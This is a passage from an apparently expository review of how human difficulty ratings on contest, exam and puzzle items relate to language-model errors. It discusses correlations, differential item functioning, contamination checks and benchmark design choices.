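A wide range is expected with so few problems. The 114 problems cover eight levels, or about 14 per level, and a correlation across 14 problems has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant. The researchers give 56 correlations with the solve rate, for seven models at eight levels. The correlations average almost exactly zero, and their standard deviation is 0.29, compared with about 0.28 from pure chance. Only one value, 0.92 for Claude 4 Sonnet at level 1, is much too large for chance, and the same model has a correlation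 of −0.44 at level 3.

The correlation is even less reliable for strong models. At its overall accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro would fail about three problems out of 14, so the correlation would depend almost entirely on which three.

M3Kang can't rule out a weak correlation like the one in SMART-840 either. Combining all eight levels gives a standard error of about 0.1 for each model's correlation, so a true correlation of 0.12 would usually go undetected. The human solve rates are precise because they come from 68,000 participants, but there are only 114 problems. The researchers could get more from the same data by averaging each model's answers over its three runs and several languages, then pooling all the problems after subtracting each level's average.

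SMART-840's scale for the setters' points gives the easiest problems the highest value, while M3Kang's gives the hardest problems the highest value. A positive correlation with these points in one paper's tables therefore means the same as a negative correlation in the other's.

### Averaging over many models

KCSAT-ML avoids both difficulties. It has enough problems, 339 from South Korea's college entrance exam, and Park and colleagues averaged each problem's results over all the models they tested, then compared the averages with the students' error rates. They did this once for models answering immediately and once for models using extended reasoning, which means writing out long working before answering.

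| Measure of difficulty | Variance explained, immediate answers | Variance explained, extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Students' error rate | 27% | 18% |
| Setters' points | 15% | 5% |

The students' error rates correspond to correlations of about 0.52 and 0.42 (ignoring the sign). The setters' points predict less, partly because every problem in the set is worth either 3 or 4 points, which is too coarse to distinguish much. When the researchers used both measures together, the error rate still had twice the weight of the points, so measuring students added information to the setters' judgement.

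The correlation of 0.52 shouldn't be compared directly with the 0.12 for GPT-4o on SMART-840, because it comes from averaging over dozens of model results. Averaging removes nearly all the luck, so perfect agreement here would give a correlation close to 1, and 0.52 indicates moderate agreement. Averaging also hides the peculiarities of individual models, so the students' error rates will usually predict a single model's results less well. The range of difficulty probably raises the correlation too, since the students' error rate reached 98% on some of these problems.

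The amount the models wrote followed the students' error rates somewhat more closely than the models' accuracy did. With extended reasoning, the models wrote about 102 more tokens (word fragments) for each percentage point increase in the students' error rate, and the correlation was 0.59. They therefore wrote about 5,000 more tokens for a problem that 80% of students failed than for one that 30% failed.

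Two other measures predicted the models' accuracy even better. Answer length explained 50% to 56% of the variance, and disagreement between models explained 77% to 79%. Park and colleagues reject both as measures of difficulty because they come from the same model answers they are supposed to predict, whereas students' error rates are available before anyone runs a model.

The human error rates come from EBSi, the learning website of South Korea's public educational broadcaster, according to an appendix, although the paper's main text calls them official. The exam authority publishes no results for individual problems, but EBSi collects answers from a large share of the examinees right after the exam. These examinees may be stronger or more motivated than the others, which would affect the problems' error rates more than their ranking by difficulty.

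The format also differed, because 203 of the 339 problems were multiple choice for the students, while the models had to produce the answer. Some students therefore guessed correctly. The researchers repeated their analysis of easy, medium and hard problems on the 136 that had never been multiple choice and found the same general pattern.

#### Less to compare as models improve

As models approach a perfect score, there are fewer mistakes to compare. Park and colleagues fitted a line for each model to see how fast its error rate rises with the students'. When GPT-5.1 answered immediately, its error rate rose by 0.74 points for each point of student error. With extended reasoning, the figure was 0.14, and for Gemini 3 Pro it was 0.01. (The starting heights that the paper gives for these lines can't be right, since they would make GPT-5.1's average error rate negative. The slopes are at least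 plausible.)

A flat line for a weak model means that its failures are largely unrelated to how hard people find the problems. Gemini 3 Pro's line is flat simply because the model solved all but two of the problems.

### A measure of where extra reasoning helps

Park and colleagues also introduce a measure called *Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain* (DRG). It compares how much extended reasoning helps on the 78 problems that at least 76% of students failed and on the 148 that no more than half of them failed. For each group, they first calculate the *sub-cohort fraction* (SCF), the share of problems on which the model's error rate is higher than the students'. They do this with reasoning off and on, then take the difference:

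DRG = (SCF off − SCF on, hard problems) − (SCF off − SCF on, easy problems)

A positive DRG means that reasoning closed more of the gap to the students on hard problems than on easy ones. Two hypothetical models, A and B, do worse than the students on every problem with reasoning off. With reasoning on, model A still does worse only on 30% of the hard problems, and model B only on 30% of the easy ones.

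| Model | Fall in SCF, hard | Fall in SCF, easy | DRG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 points | 100 points | −30 |
| B | 100 points | 70 points | +30 |

Model A fails where students fail, and its DRG is negative. The paper's first figure reverses the signs for a similar pair of models, showing +18 for the model that fails on the hard problems and −4 for the one that fails on the easy problems. If both models start from the same point, the formula gives a negative value for the first and a positive value for the second, so the formula is a more reliable guide than the figure.

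The measure also depends on how the model did without reasoning, so two models with the same failures when reasoning is on can have different DRG values if their failures differed when it was off. The standard also varies by problem. A model that succeeds once in five tries counts as better than the students on a problem that 90% of them fail, while a model that succeeds four times in five counts as worse on a problem that only 10% fail.

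GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have almost the same accuracy at full effort (94.1% and 93.2%), but their DRG values are −4.0 and +18.0. Across 22 model families, the correlation between DRG and accuracy was only 0.34, so DRG measures something other than accuracy. Small differences in DRG mean little, though, because each hard problem is worth 1.3 points, which puts a score of −4 only about three hard problems from zero. Park and colleagues warn that DRG shows where the gains fall but does not measure the quality of the reasoning.

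A simpler way to find out whether a model fails on the same problems as people is to list its failures next to the human error rates. In the paper, GPT-OSS-120B correctly answered 4 with little reasoning on a problem that 38% of students failed. With more reasoning, it wrote thousands of tokens and got the problem wrong in all five runs, with answers such as 16. In contrast, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B with reasoning solved 9 of the 23 problems that at least 93% of students had failed, while a version four times larger solved none of them without reasoning. Changing how much a model reasons can therefore change which problems are harder for it, although their difficulty for students stays the same.

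### When errors do follow human difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that problems harder for people also tend to be harder for models, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text, using 15 wordings of the instructions for each kind of task.

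The difficulty scale runs from 0 to 100 and represents the percentage of failures that people would expect from an average person. Difficulty depends on the number of carries for addition and the number of letters for anagrams. The anagram "efe" scores 18, while "ngiotuq" scores 50. Every model gave noticeably fewer correct answers as difficulty rose. The correlation between difficulty and correctness was high on every task, except for the BLOOM models on addition.

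This seems to contradict SMART-840. The disagreement is unlikely to arise from children's solve rates on contest problems being a poor measure of difficulty, since most of the problems had answers from thousands of children. Zhou and colleagues' scale is further from human performance than these solve rates, because it reflects what people expect instead of how many succeed.

The range of difficulty is a better explanation. Their additions run from one to 100 digits, while Kangaroo setters choose every problem in a paper to suit children in the same two grades. If solve rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a single answer per problem would give a correlation of 0.58 under perfect agreement, compared with 0.375 for the narrower spread. Averaging over 15 wordings would raise the correlation further. It also matters that a single feature, such as the number of carries, makes all the additions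 harder, whereas one Kangaroo problem may be hard because of its wording and the next because of its picture.

Even so, the researchers found no range of human difficulty in which the models were safe to rely on. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the easiest level. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard problems, with no clear gain on the easy ones. The researchers give the example of models that can add 50-digit numbers but fail to add 3913 and 92. A benchmark designer could therefore use a scale like this to predict that a model will do worse on a harder group of problems, but couldn't assume that it will solve all the easy ones.

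### Newer models and adult test-takers

Several recent studies have compared models with adults. Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations*, had official student results for thousands of questions that are not publicly available, which makes it less likely that the models had seen them. Their results for text-only questions were:

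| | First exam | Second exam |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,227 | 3,244 |
| Correlation between student and model difficulty | 0.318 | 0.333 |
| Hard for students (30% or fewer solved them) | 128 | 197 |
| Hard for models (at least two top models missed them) | 93 | 323 |
| Hard for both | 12 | 40 |
| Expected in both by chance | 4 | 20 |

With more than 3,000 questions per exam, these correlations are clearly above zero, and they are higher than the 0.13 that Li and colleagues found for the American medical exam. The questions that are hard for students and those that are hard for models overlap two or three times as much as they would by chance, but most questions that are hard for one group are not hard for the other. On the 128 questions in the first exam that students found hardest, the students averaged 22%, while GPT-5.4 missed one.

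Dutch word puzzles show a similar mixture. *The Shared Word* (2026) groups the puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, an older open model, solved 47% of the puzzles with three correct judgments and 18% of those with none. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles with no correct judgments. The researchers inspected these puzzles by hand and found no single cause, so they concluded that the model was better at finding and judging possible answers.

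Three judgments are a rough measure of difficulty. If half of all people can solve a puzzle, there is a one-in-eight chance that three people will all miss it, so some of the 43 puzzles were probably easier than they looked. This would make the model's result a little less surprising.

Models also miss some problems that most people solve. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared people and models on word puzzles with spelling constraints. More than 83% of people found "loll" and 84% found "illicit", but the models missed each word 98.3% of the time. Both words contain a double L. The models also agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard (an average correlation of 0.457) more than any of them agreed with people. The two measures of agreement aren't fully comparable, because only one is based on whole puzzles,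 but they suggest that the models' mistakes have common causes that human difficulty doesn't capture.

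## Finding out why human and machine difficulty differ

A model that fails problems most children solve may be reasoning differently from a child, but it may also have trouble reading the pictures or have taken a different version of the test. Designers can often check these simpler explanations with data they already have. The easiest check is to sort the problems by type.

### The mix of problems

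In the study of whole Math Kangaroo papers by Cherian and colleagues, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro did better on the papers for older children. But those papers also contain far more problems without a picture:

| | Grades 1 and 2 | Grades 11 and 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems that are text only | 10.8% | 51.3% |
| Children: text / picture problems | 64.5% / 68.0% | 65.9% / 65.2% |
| GPT-4o: text / picture problems | 92.3% / 36.5% | 66.2% / 32.9% |
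| Gemini Pro: text / picture problems | 69.2% / 20.6% | 61.0% / 20.6% |

The children did about equally well on both kinds, so the mix hardly affects their averages. It matters a great deal for the models. To remove its effect, one can give both papers the same mix:

adjusted score = share of text × text score + share of pictures × picture score

GPT-4o did better on both kinds of problem in the papers for grades 1 and 2 than in those for grades 11 and 12. Its overall score was lower for the youngest children only because their papers have so few text problems. The trend reverses if both groups have the oldest children's mix of problems. GPT-4o would then score 0.513 × 92.3 + 0.487 × 36.5, or about 65%, for grades 1 and 2, compared with 50% for grades 11 and 12. The gap is smaller with the youngest children's mix, which gives about 42% for grades 1 and 2 and 37% for grades 11 and 12.

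The 92% comes from only about 13 problems, of which GPT-4o solved 12. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 67%, which would bring the adjusted score down to about 52%. That is still no worse than the score for grades 11 and 12.

Gemini Pro is an even clearer case, because the whole rise in its overall score, from about 26% to 41%, comes from the larger share of text problems in the higher grades. Its score on picture problems stays between 19.6% and 21.8% at all six grade levels, which is what guessing would give. Its text score is lower on the problems for the oldest children than on those for the youngest.

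The lower levels of M3Kang, the Catalan dataset, also have more picture problems, but Torres-Camps and colleagues found that this did not fully explain the models' weak results there. At higher levels, most models did better on picture problems and worse on text problems. The researchers examined the problems and found that pictures at the lower levels mainly test visual understanding, while at the higher levels the text often contains enough information to solve the problem without the picture. A benchmark designer should therefore at least separate problems that need the picture from those that don't.

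The effect of a problem's format can also be mistaken for the effect of its subject. Models in both studies did poorly in geometry and logic. In M3Kang, 513 of the 603 geometry problems have a figure, compared with 24 of the 178 algebra problems. The models did much better on geometry problems without a figure. A designer who looked only at subjects might conclude that the models can't do geometry.

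The mix of picture and text problems explains much less of the weak item-by-item agreement within a grade. For grades 11 and 12, whether a problem has a picture accounts for about 11% of the variation in GPT-4o's answers. Since the children found both kinds equally hard, removing that variation would raise a correlation of 0.20 with their solve rates only to about 0.21. The effect could be larger in the Catalan contest, because people did better on picture problems than on text problems, while the models did worse. In either case, most of the disagreement is between problems of the same type, so the next step has to be checking individual items.

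### Testing one item at a time

An item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when it is harder for one group than another among test-takers with the same overall ability. The most common check is the Mantel-Haenszel test, which sorts test-takers into bands by score and compares the groups within each band.

Suppose 200 people and 80 models take a test that includes a star-counting puzzle. Their scores on the other items put half of each group in a low band and half in a high one. The results on the puzzle are:

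| Band | People: right / wrong | Models: right / wrong | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 / 40 | 10 / 30 | 4.5 |
| High | 90 / 10 | 24 / 16 | 6.0 |

In the low band, the people's odds of success are 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 and the models' are 10 ÷ 30 = 0.33, so the people's odds are 4.5 times as high. The test combines the bands into one ratio, where N is the number of test-takers in a band:

common odds ratio = sum of (people right × models wrong ÷ N) ÷ sum of (people wrong × models right ÷ N)

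Each band has 140 test-takers, so the top of the fraction is 60 × 30 ÷ 140 + 90 × 16 ÷ 140 = 23.1, and the bottom is 40 × 10 ÷ 140 + 10 × 24 ÷ 140 = 4.6. The ratio is about 5.1, so the puzzle is much harder for models than for people with similar scores on the rest of the test.

Zeinfeld and colleagues use guidelines from ETS, an American testing organisation, under which a ratio below 1.5 is negligible and one of 2 or more is large. For an item that favours models, the same limits apply to the reciprocal of the ratio. A single ratio can hide DIF that changes direction, because the effects may cancel out if an item favours people in the low band and models in the high band. Logistic regression avoids this by letting the gap between the groups vary with ability.

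Zeinfeld and colleagues used both methods on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. They pooled 20 runs of each of six chatbots and removed students whose scores were outside the chatbots' range. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 entrance exam items. Logistic regression, with a minimum effect size, flagged 10 on each. (The directions in the Mantel-Haenszel table seem to be reversed. It lists a chemistry question that 92% of students and 48% of chatbot runs solved as one that favours chatbots.)

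*Gender Fairness within the Force Concept Inventory* (2017), a study of a physics test, explains that DIF analysis drops the assumption that the groups are equally able and assumes instead that the total score is an accurate measure of ability. When three-quarters of the items show DIF, it is doubtful whether the score used for matching means the same thing for both groups.

#### When the total score is the wrong match

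GPT-4o's results on the Kangaroo papers show what goes wrong when this assumption fails. Suppose that a child with the same total score as GPT-4o does equally well on text and picture problems:

| Paper | Matched child | Odds ratio, picture problems | Odds ratio, text problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1 and 2 | 42% on both kinds | 1.3 in the child's favour | 16 in GPT-4o's favour |
| Grades 11 and 12 | 50% on both kinds | 2.0 in the child's favour | 2.0 in GPT-4o's favour |

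GPT-4o is about equally bad at problems with pictures on both papers, yet its disadvantage looks negligible on the youngest children's paper and large on the other. Nearly all the problems for the youngest children have pictures, so matching on the total score there mostly means matching on the ability to solve picture problems. DIF is measured relative to the rest of the test, so it can't show that every item is too hard for a model. A model that does badly on everything would have a lower total and be matched with weaker children.

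Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found a similar effect when they compared models from two developers. They used 398 items from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three ability bands. When they matched models on a single overall score, 13 items showed DIF. HarmBench items are of three kinds, namely direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When they matched models on a separate score for each kind, only one item showed DIF.

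A designer comparing children with models on a picture problem should likewise match them by their scores on picture problems. This finds the pictures that are unusually hard for models, but it hides any general weakness with pictures because the matching score already includes it. Stewart and colleagues caution that their narrower scores could have hidden real differences between the developers in the same way. Reporting both analyses is best, because the broad match shows which kinds of problem differ and the narrow match shows which problems stand out within a kind.

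Testing hundreds of items also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, about 20 of 398 items would show DIF by chance. Stewart and colleagues therefore simulated 5,000 sets of answers in which the developer made no difference, and recorded the largest test statistic in each set. They flagged an item only if its statistic exceeded 95% of those maxima.

#### Too few models, and too much alike

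If the 80 models in the star-counting example were independent, chance would produce such a large gap less than once in a million tries. The result would be far weaker evidence if they were four models run 20 times each, because two models that share a fault in reading small shapes would account for 40 of the 80 answers.

*Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023) found that ChatGPT's total scores over repeated runs were much less spread out than students' scores, and that there were far more items on which it nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. The models are long out of date, but treating repeated runs like separate students is still a statistical problem. Zeinfeld and colleagues analysed 120 chatbot runs, which came from six chatbots, an older and a newer version from each of three families.

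They tested for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random samples of students, 50 times for each exam. This check is useful, but it doesn't show how often six closely related chatbots would produce a false alarm, because the students in those samples are separate people.

A simple precaution is to look at each model separately and count how many differ from people in the same direction. Six unrelated models would all do so by chance only about 3% of the time. If the six effectively amount to three families, that rises to 25%, so testing more families helps much more than retesting the same ones.

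Matching also becomes impossible when a model is stronger than nearly all the people. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored 99.7% of the participants at one level of the Catalan contest. If each level had about 8,500 participants, only around 25 would have done as well or better. With so few people to match, researchers would need to find stronger people or harder items.

#### When the whole test changes meaning

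DIF concerns single items. *Measurement invariance* is the broader requirement that test-takers with the same underlying ability or trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, argue that researchers can't interpret a model's score on a human test as they would a person's unless they have tested for measurement invariance.

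The clearest failures come from personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) found that estimates of how strongly each question reflects its intended trait differed substantially between language models and people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports an experiment where three models tended to agree both with statements indicating a trait and with statements indicating its opposite. The models' answers did not show the five personality traits that organise people's answers. Some of the usual reliability figures were still good, because a test-taker's answers can consistently reflect something other than what the test is meant to measure.

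Arithmetic puzzles have right answers, so a habit of agreeing can't distort the results in this way. But the warning about reliability still applies, because consistent answers from a model don't by themselves show that the puzzles measure the same thing in the model as in children.

### Problems the model has seen before

A model may solve a problem that people find hard because the problem and its solution were in its training data. The Kangaroo contest's past papers, for example, are public. Cherian and colleagues suggest that training data may also contain more olympiad-style problems than puzzles like those for first- and second-graders, which would help models on the papers for older children even if the exact problems weren't in the data.

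If a model does well because it saw the problems in training, its accuracy should drop on problems published after its training data ends. Park and colleagues looked for this drop in KCSAT-ML, their set of South Korean exam problems. GPT-5's training data ends around September 2024, and the last exam in the set took place that November, but they found no drop. They also argue that a model that remembered the answers wouldn't need to reason first, yet GPT-5 solved 7.7% of the problems when it had to answer immediately and 94.1% with extended reasoning.

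This is good evidence that models aren't recalling final answers, but weaker evidence that they aren't recalling methods, which might help only when a model writes out its working, as the researchers acknowledge. The comparison over time is also imprecise, because the 339 problems are spread over 12 exams, or about 28 per exam. At GPT-5's accuracy, a drop of less than about nine percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The last exam also counts as new only for models whose training data ends before it.

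In their position paper on item-level data, Jiang and colleagues recommend another check that human testing programmes already use, which is to watch for shifts in the statistics of reused items. If an old problem suddenly becomes easy for new models while similar problems stay hard, it may have leaked.

The best fix is to test models on a new paper before anyone publishes the solutions. A designer could arrange this with the contest organiser, then compare the results with those on old problems of similar difficulty for children. Reliably detecting a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% takes about 300 new problems and 300 old ones. One year's Kangaroo contest has 168 problems, so two years of papers would be enough. Changing the numbers in old problems is quicker, but may also change how hard they are for children.

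### Guessing and unusable answers

A model that scores close to the guessing rate of 20% on any group of five-option problems may only be guessing. Gemini Pro's correct answers on picture problems could all be luck, in which case correlating them with children's solve rates would not show which pictures are hard for the model.

A score well *below* 20% usually has another cause. In the study by Cherian and colleagues, one small open model, XGEN-MM-Phi3, averaged 8%. Many of the open models' answers were in the wrong form, and the researchers counted those as failures. Torres-Camps and colleagues had the same problem with several small models. A designer should report unusable answers separately, because a model that can't follow the instructions would be as likely to fail an easy problem as a hard one.

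Asking a model the same question several times, with the options in a different order each time, can help detect guessing. With five options, a model that guesses blindly has a 1 in 3,125 chance of being right all five times. If it keeps choosing the same wrong answer, it is probably making a consistent mistake, like the children who fell for the traps in the Austrian contest.

Children's guessing depends on the scoring rules, so the model's instructions should include the same option to leave an answer blank and the same penalty for wrong answers.

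### Changes in the answer format

Park and colleagues removed the answer options from KCSAT-ML's multiple-choice problems. Answering immediately, GPT-5.1 scored about 20% with the options and less than 10% without them.

Because the students did have the options, guessing could move a problem into an easier group. Suppose 45% of students know how to solve a problem. In short-answer form, 55% fail, which puts it in the researchers' medium group. With five options, a fifth of that 55% guess correctly, so only 44% fail and the problem counts as easy. Of the 78 problems in the hard group, 69 were originally short-answer, compared with only 37 of the 148 easy ones, so some of the gap between the groups reflects the format.

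The problems that were always short-answer are the natural control:

| Average accuracy with extended reasoning | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 339 problems | 83.0% | 69.7% | 58.6% |
| The 136 unchanged problems | 85.1% | 78.1% | 58.9% |

The order is the same, so the change of format didn't create it. Results for individual models are less certain. DRG measures whether reasoning helps more on hard problems than on easy ones, and its correlation between the unchanged problems and the full set was 0.72. That supports a general pattern, but some models could still rank differently on the two sets.

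Some problems can't be answered without their options. For example, one M3Kang problem shows several unfoldings of a box and asks which *cannot* come from a path that a boy drew on the box. The designer has to keep the options for such a problem or leave the problem out.

The instructions given to a model affect its score as much as the answer options do. When Cherian and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer without explaining its steps, its score fell from 49.5% to 17.6% on number problems and from 63.4% to 31.5% on algebra. Children in the contest can work through a problem before choosing an answer. The order of difficulty for a model that has to answer at once should therefore be compared with the order for children who also have no time to think, but nobody has tested children this way.

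### Time pressure on children

The 5-point problems come last in a Kangaroo paper, so their solve rates may be low partly because children are tired or run out of time. A model usually receives each problem separately, so neither factor affects its results.

How blanks are counted can make this worse or hide it. Cherian and colleagues divide correct answers by attempts. Suppose 100 children take a paper, 60 reach the last problem and 30 solve it. If only those 60 count as attempting it, the solve rate is 50% and describes the faster children. If all 100 count, the rate is 30% and reflects both the problem's difficulty and the shortage of time.

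A rising number of blank answers toward the end of a paper is the usual sign of time pressure, although children may also skip problems because they are hard. The clearest test is to give half of a trial group the problems in reverse order. If 45% of children solve a problem when it comes first and 30% when it comes last, its position accounts for 15 percentage points. A designer who can't run a trial could compare models and children on the earlier problems only, but that would leave out most of the hard ones.

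Putting a time limit on the model doesn't solve the problem. Park and colleagues estimated whether each model would finish a full exam within the students' 100 minutes, but they note that this depends on the hardware and the service running the model. A faster computer would let the same model finish in time without making any exam question easier for it.

### Ceilings

A correlation can be misleading when a model's score is nearly perfect. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% on KCSAT-ML, failing only two problems. Even if both were two standard deviations harder than average for students, the correlation between the model's failures and the students' error rates would be only about 0.15. Someone who saw that correlation without the score might conclude that different problems are hard for the model than for students, when the model solves almost every problem.

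For this reason, the number of failures should appear next to every correlation. Stewart and colleagues took the same precaution before their DIF analysis. They dropped three of their four safety datasets because models passed 92% to 94% of the time, which left only HarmBench with enough variation to study.

When a model fails too few problems to compare with people's failures, the best remedy is to use harder problems that people have also tried. Another is to limit the model's reasoning so that it fails more often. GPT-5.1 solved 93.2% of the KCSAT-ML problems at full effort and 73.7% at a low setting, which raises the number of failures to compare with the students' from 23 to about 89. However, the resulting difficulty ranking describes the model at the low setting, and some of the problems it fails there may be no harder for it than others once it can reason at length.

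### What the item tests in each group

Once a designer has dealt with these causes, some problems will probably still be easy for children and hard for models, or the reverse. The remaining question is whether such a problem measures the same skill in both groups, which is a question of *validity*.

A third-grade problem from Cherian and colleagues' paper shows how the skills can differ. Four puzzle pieces fit together into a rectangle with a calculation on it, and the child must give the result. The hard part for a child is fitting the shapes together. GPT-4o ignored the shapes and tried to arrange the symbols 3, 2, 1 and + into a correct equation. Gemini Pro described how to fit the pieces together, then produced the calculation 18 + 6 and chose 24, which was wrong. Neither answer shows much about whether the model could do the arithmetic.

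A puzzle that asks how many stars are in a picture may likewise test counting in a six-year-old and picture-reading in a model. The child sees the stars easily but may lose count, while the model can count a list of any reasonable length but may not see where one star ends and the next begins. The children's solve rate then measures how hard the counting is, so there is no reason to expect it to predict the model's result.

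Text problems can have the same fault. Jiang and colleagues analysed 1,000 items from a test of basic deduction. In a typical item, the model reads which animals are afraid of which, and that Emily is a wolf, and must work out what Emily is afraid of. The items fell into three clusters based on models' results, and the clusters largely matched the correct answer, such as "mouse" or "wolf". The models' results therefore depended partly on which animal they tended to name. A person who understood the rule would presumably do equally well whichever animal was the answer.

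Sühr and colleagues conclude from problems of this kind that researchers should stop using human tests for AI and develop AI-specific tests instead. Jiang and colleagues reply that a focus on people is not itself a flaw, since AI evaluation is meant to serve people, and that the real fault is that benchmarks don't make clear what they measure. Their reply is convincing for benchmarks whose designers check individual items, but not for a benchmark that relies on children's solve rates alone.

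For picture puzzles, a designer can separate reading the picture from reasoning about it by giving the model three versions of each item: the original, one with an exact description in place of the picture, and one with neither. If a model solves 40% of the originals, 95% of the versions with a description and 20% of those with neither, its main difficulty is reading the pictures. If it does as well without a picture or description as it does on the originals, the items don't need their pictures.

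The description must not solve any of the puzzle for the model, however. "There are 17 stars" gives away the answer to a counting puzzle, while a list of the stars' positions still leaves the model to count them. If the puzzle asks which stick is in the middle of a pile, even a careful description of which stick crosses over which may remove most of what makes it hard for a child. The designer can check this by reading the description to some children and seeing whether more of them solve the puzzle than solve the original.
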